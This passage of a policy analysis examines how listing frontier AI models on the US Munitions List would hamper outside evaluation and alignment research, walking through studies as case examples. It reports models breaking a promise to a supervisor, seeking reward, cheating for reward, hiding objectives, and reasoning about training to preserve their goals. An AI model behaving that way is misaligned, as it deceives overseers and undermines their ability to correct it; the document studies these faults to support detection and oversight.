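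The State Department would have to make this second kind of testing quick. It could approve named evaluators for several years, let labs add each new model by notifying DDTC, and keep the power to suspend any evaluator that leaked information. It could require individual licences only for access to weights. Some risk would remain, because filters don't catch everything and a reasoning trace might reveal part of a training method. But the lab could log every question, and the evaluators would never hold a copy of the model.

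Evaluators would also need to be free to publish their conclusions. The lab and the government could remove controlled details from a report, but neither should be able to change its conclusions or stop evaluators from saying that a model failed.

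## What would happen to alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. They often have to look inside a model or watch it change during training, while outside evaluators mostly test finished models. Controls on technical data would therefore hinder alignment researchers more often than evaluators, especially those working outside the labs or outside the United States.

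### What the research needs from a lab

Interpretability researchers need the weights because they study the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers who study how models develop bad traits need several checkpoints from one training run, and often permission to train copies further. Both groups need researchers outside the lab who can repeat their experiments, because a lab has reasons to prefer some results.

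| Work | What researchers need | Controlled material, if State listed the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models of training | Equations and small simulations | None |
| Tests of behaviour | Questions and answers | Little, outside weapons subjects |
| Replication elsewhere | Enough detail to repeat the experiment | Settings and procedures specific to the listed model |
| Interpretability | Weights and internal activity | The weights themselves |
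| Studies of how traits arise | Checkpoints, training code and retrained copies | Almost everything the lab holds on the model |

The theoretical work can go a long way without a lab's help. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, can track how a trait spreads during this process. In its simplest form, the equation is

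Δs̄ = Cov(w, s)

where s measures the trait in each answer, s̄ is its average, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are flattering. A round of training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.14 on average, and of the others by 0.94. The covariance is 0.042, so the flattering share rises to 34.2%, even if the grader never looked for flattery.

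The first experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* used a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits spread when they tended to accompany high-quality actions, even though the reward didn't depend on them. *Physics of RL* uses another toy model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to pursue reward for its own sake. ITAR wouldn't restrict any of this mathematics, but values of w and s that a lab measured while training a listed model might well be technical data.

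### Tracing the reward-seeking study

A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it expects its grader to reward. This is hard to detect because a good grader rewards what the developers want anyway. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies lean towards the style they were taught the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

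The experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Training on documents about what the grader rewarded had more effect on later checkpoints. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs for its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The trend was weaker on some coding tests, and all the checkpoints came from one run, but a second honesty test showed the same pattern.

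Six of the eight authors were at Apollo Research and two at OpenAI. Suppose State had already listed o3, and the Apollo researchers were foreign persons working in London. The coding-style part of the project would then have met these controls:

1. OpenAI picks the four checkpoints. Its eligible staff could use them freely, but sending one to London would require a licence.
2. Apollo writes the documents. The study used 24 invented worlds with about 4,600 documents each, or some 110,000 in all. They contain nothing true about how o3 works, so Apollo could write them without permission.
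3. OpenAI trains 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 altogether. Each is a complete, modified version of a listed model. Explaining the training system to Apollo would require an assistance agreement.
4. Both teams read the results. The tests produced roughly 600,000 samples. Most contain ordinary Python code, but the model's reasoning might reveal something about its training. At one minute per sample, checking them all would take about 10,000 hours, so OpenAI would have to rely on a filter.
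5. The authors publish. The percentages would probably survive prepublication review, while details of the checkpoints might not.

Much of the paper needed no controlled material. It tests its method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please, though it did less well on other tasks with the copy trained to please users. The paper also tests models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15.

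If Højmark and colleagues had been limited to open models, they would have had a validated test but no evidence of how a frontier lab's own training changes a model. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 also suggests that researchers can't safely infer a listed model's behaviour from an open model's.

### Tracing the paper on training dynamics

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has seven authors, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework is meant to help developers find which pressures made a bad trait spread, so that they can treat the cause.

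The authors could develop the mathematics and test it on public models without approval. Sharing data would be harder if OpenAI and Anthropic contributed measurements from their own listed models. An American at one lab could show the data to an American at the other without a licence, but each lab would need separate approval for its own data before a foreign colleague at Apollo could see it. The authors would be tempted to leave those measurements out. They could still publish the same equations, but with less evidence that they hold for the most capable models.

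### How far open models can replace closed ones

Open models let outside researchers check a lab's findings. During a training course, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) repeated the reward-seeking test on Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after the relevant training. The effect didn't appear. This shows that reinforcement learning need not produce the effect, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently. Finding out what made o3 different would require access to its checkpoints.

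Commercial secrecy already limits this kind of checking. OpenAI found that training a model on realistic examples of good conduct improved its behaviour much more broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat the result, but had to create their own training material because they didn't know the details of OpenAI's. They succeeded with the open model gpt-oss-20b and got much weaker results with others. OpenAI could choose to release its material, but if ITAR covered it, the company might also need the government's consent.

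A lab can sometimes recreate one model's fault in another model that anyone may study. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of a test model that exploited flaws in its reward system and hid this, so other researchers can now practise finding the hidden objective. Replicas work well for studying known faults, but researchers can't use them to find unknown faults in the original.

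More safety research would probably move to Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones. Some research already uses them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses Llama and the Chinese model Qwen to study how a judge's scores can pass a trait to another model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that another Chinese model occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later training. The model seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

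Americans could usually publish findings like these without a licence, but they might need State Department approval to help the Chinese developer fix the problem. If a Munitions List entry described models by their abilities, it might cover a sufficiently capable foreign model, and advising the developer on how to modify that model could be a defense service. The State Department has a policy of denial for China, so it would be unlikely to approve the help, even though the repair might make everyone safer.

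### Fellows, universities and researchers abroad

Much alignment research comes from fellowships, which pair newcomers with experienced mentors for a few months. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies whether AI agents gradually depart from the goals they are given. The paper came from the MATS fellowship and lists affiliations at the University of Amsterdam, Berkeley and Apollo. A similar project on a listed model might need an agreement covering several organisations before the fellows could begin.

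There seems to be no published breakdown of safety fellows by nationality, or count of how much recent safety research uses open or closed models. The closest figures cover AI research as a whole. Besides the 70% of leading US-based researchers who were foreign-born or foreign-educated, Just Security reports that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. These shares could be higher or lower in safety research, but a rule that excluded most Chinese visa holders would remove some of the field's potential recruits.

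A delay matters more when a placement is short. If a licence took 43 days, the average in the earlier example, a foreign fellow would spend half of a 12-week placement waiting for it. Mentors would probably give foreign fellows projects on open models and reserve work on listed models for Americans. Foreign fellows could still learn the methods, but they would finish with less experience of the systems that labs most need people to study.

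University groups could keep using open models, but the fundamental research provision wouldn't let their foreign students work with a listed model. A professor in Amsterdam couldn't avoid the problem by using a computer in California, because a lab engineer who helped run her experiment might be providing a defense service.

### How controls could help alignment

If controls delayed outside access to a listed model by six months, researchers would have that much longer to find its faults before less careful developers could run it or train it further. Rivals would also learn less from the lab's published training methods, which might slow the development of the next dangerous model. However, the original lab could keep building at full speed. The extra time would help alignment only if someone used it for safety work, which ITAR doesn't require.

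Controls might also make it easier to share dangerous findings with a few people. A lab that discovers how to bring out a harmful behaviour may tell almost nobody, because it fears a recipient will pass the method on. Under ITAR, deliberately passing it to an unauthorised foreign person would be a crime. A standing group of vetted researchers from several labs could exchange full transcripts and test each other's fixes. The National Nuclear Security Administration did something similar when it gave Anthropic a restricted list of warning signs, which the company used to build a useful filter.

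If a finding would help attackers more than defenders, sharing it within such a group would be better than publishing it or staying silent. But labs could create one by contract, and the government could clear its members to see any classified material, without putting models on the Munitions List.

### How controls could harm it

Researchers would lose the most access during training, when problems begin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's shorter account of the reward-seeking study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) urge labs to audit checkpoints during training as well as finished models. They warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests because it behaves as the grader wants. An outsider who could only question the finished model might see the good behaviour and miss the reason for it.

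Controls would also delay safety work more than capabilities work. On the first day, 134 of the 200 people in the hypothetical research group could keep working, and those building a more capable model might need nobody from outside. A safety project that depended on six researchers in London would have to wait for approval. If approval took 45 days and the lab replaced its model every two months, those researchers would have about two weeks with each model. As with outside evaluators, a standing agreement could remove much of this delay.

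A lab with too few eligible staff could run more AI agents to do some of the missing researchers' work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models, and they outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

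But these agents worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from work that humans find hard to judge, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Someone also has to find the failures that no benchmark measures yet. Outsiders are useful for this because they suspect different problems than the people who built the model do, and they don't have a launch date to meet.

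### Drafting an exemption for safety research

The State Department could write an exemption for safety research into a Munitions List entry, but it couldn't rely on the researchers' purpose alone. Training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, owes much to alignment researchers, and it also helped turn language models into successful commercial products. An exemption would work better if it also considered what someone could do with the information. It might let a lab share technical data about a listed model without a licence if:

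- the data is mainly useful for detecting, measuring, explaining or reducing harmful behaviour;
- it would not significantly help a competent reader reproduce or increase the ability that led State to list the model;
- it contains no weights, no substantial part of the training data and no unpublished weapons information;
- the recipient belongs to a research group that State has approved, and the lab records what it shared.

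Nobody can vet every reader of a published paper, so the first three conditions would have to be enough for publication. By design, a method's effect on ordinary usefulness doesn't count under the second condition. If State listed a model for its hacking ability, a method that stopped the model from lying about whether it had finished a spreadsheet could qualify, even though it also made the model a better office assistant.

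Some safety work would still be hard to classify. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Its audit quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The method makes models easier to check, but it also teaches a small model to carry out demanding investigations. Similarly, the agents that Chen and colleagues built could probably search for ways to improve hacking if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with hacking ones.

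Studying how training changes a model can also make training cheaper. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* finds regular patterns across 13 models and ten training algorithms. Its method predicts the final result from an early stretch of training, which makes training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of reasoning performance. A safety team might want such predictions to catch a bad trait early, but a rival would also want them because they save money.

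In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training one model on a large collection of experiments on another, so that the first can answer questions about the second, such as whether it has a hidden objective. A huge collection of a listed model's answers could help someone train an imitation, even though a single experiment may reveal very little about the model.

The draft exemption might treat these cases as follows, if each involved a listed model:

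| Material | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Promise-breaking rates at different checkpoints | Exempt | They show that a fault grows, but not how to build the model |
| The 144 retrained copies | Licence needed | Each contains the full weights |
| A method for training an auditor | Exempt if it doesn't noticeably improve the listed ability | The lab would have to test for this |
| The weights of an auditor built from the listed model | Licence needed | The auditor keeps most of the original's abilities |
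| A training change that reduces deception | Exempt, unless it also raises the listed ability | Other gains in usefulness don't matter |
| Software that automates the search for such changes | Probably needs a licence | A user could point it at the listed ability |
| Settings that make training much faster | Licence needed | They would help a rival reproduce the model |
| A large collection of experiments for an oversight model | Licence needed; short extracts may be exempt | The full set could help train an imitation |

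Someone would have to decide the doubtful cases. A lab deciding alone could label profitable research as safety research, but if the State Department had to decide each case in advance, researchers would be back to waiting for a licence. A reasonable compromise would let the lab decide, have State inspect a sample afterwards, and withdraw the exemption from labs that abused it. State could waive penalties for honest mistakes, since otherwise lawyers would tell researchers not to use the exemption.

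### Whether alignment would gain overall

Without such an exemption, full ITAR control would probably set alignment research back, mostly by restricting what researchers need to tell each other about a model. Most of the benefit would come from keeping weights from spreading, which the government could pursue through a narrower control like Commerce's entry 4E091.

If one leaked model would do immediate and severe damage, losing some outside critics for six months might be justified to keep that model contained, particularly if the lab stopped making it more capable in the meantime. If the lab kept going, it would build the next model with fewer people able to tell it what was wrong with the last one.
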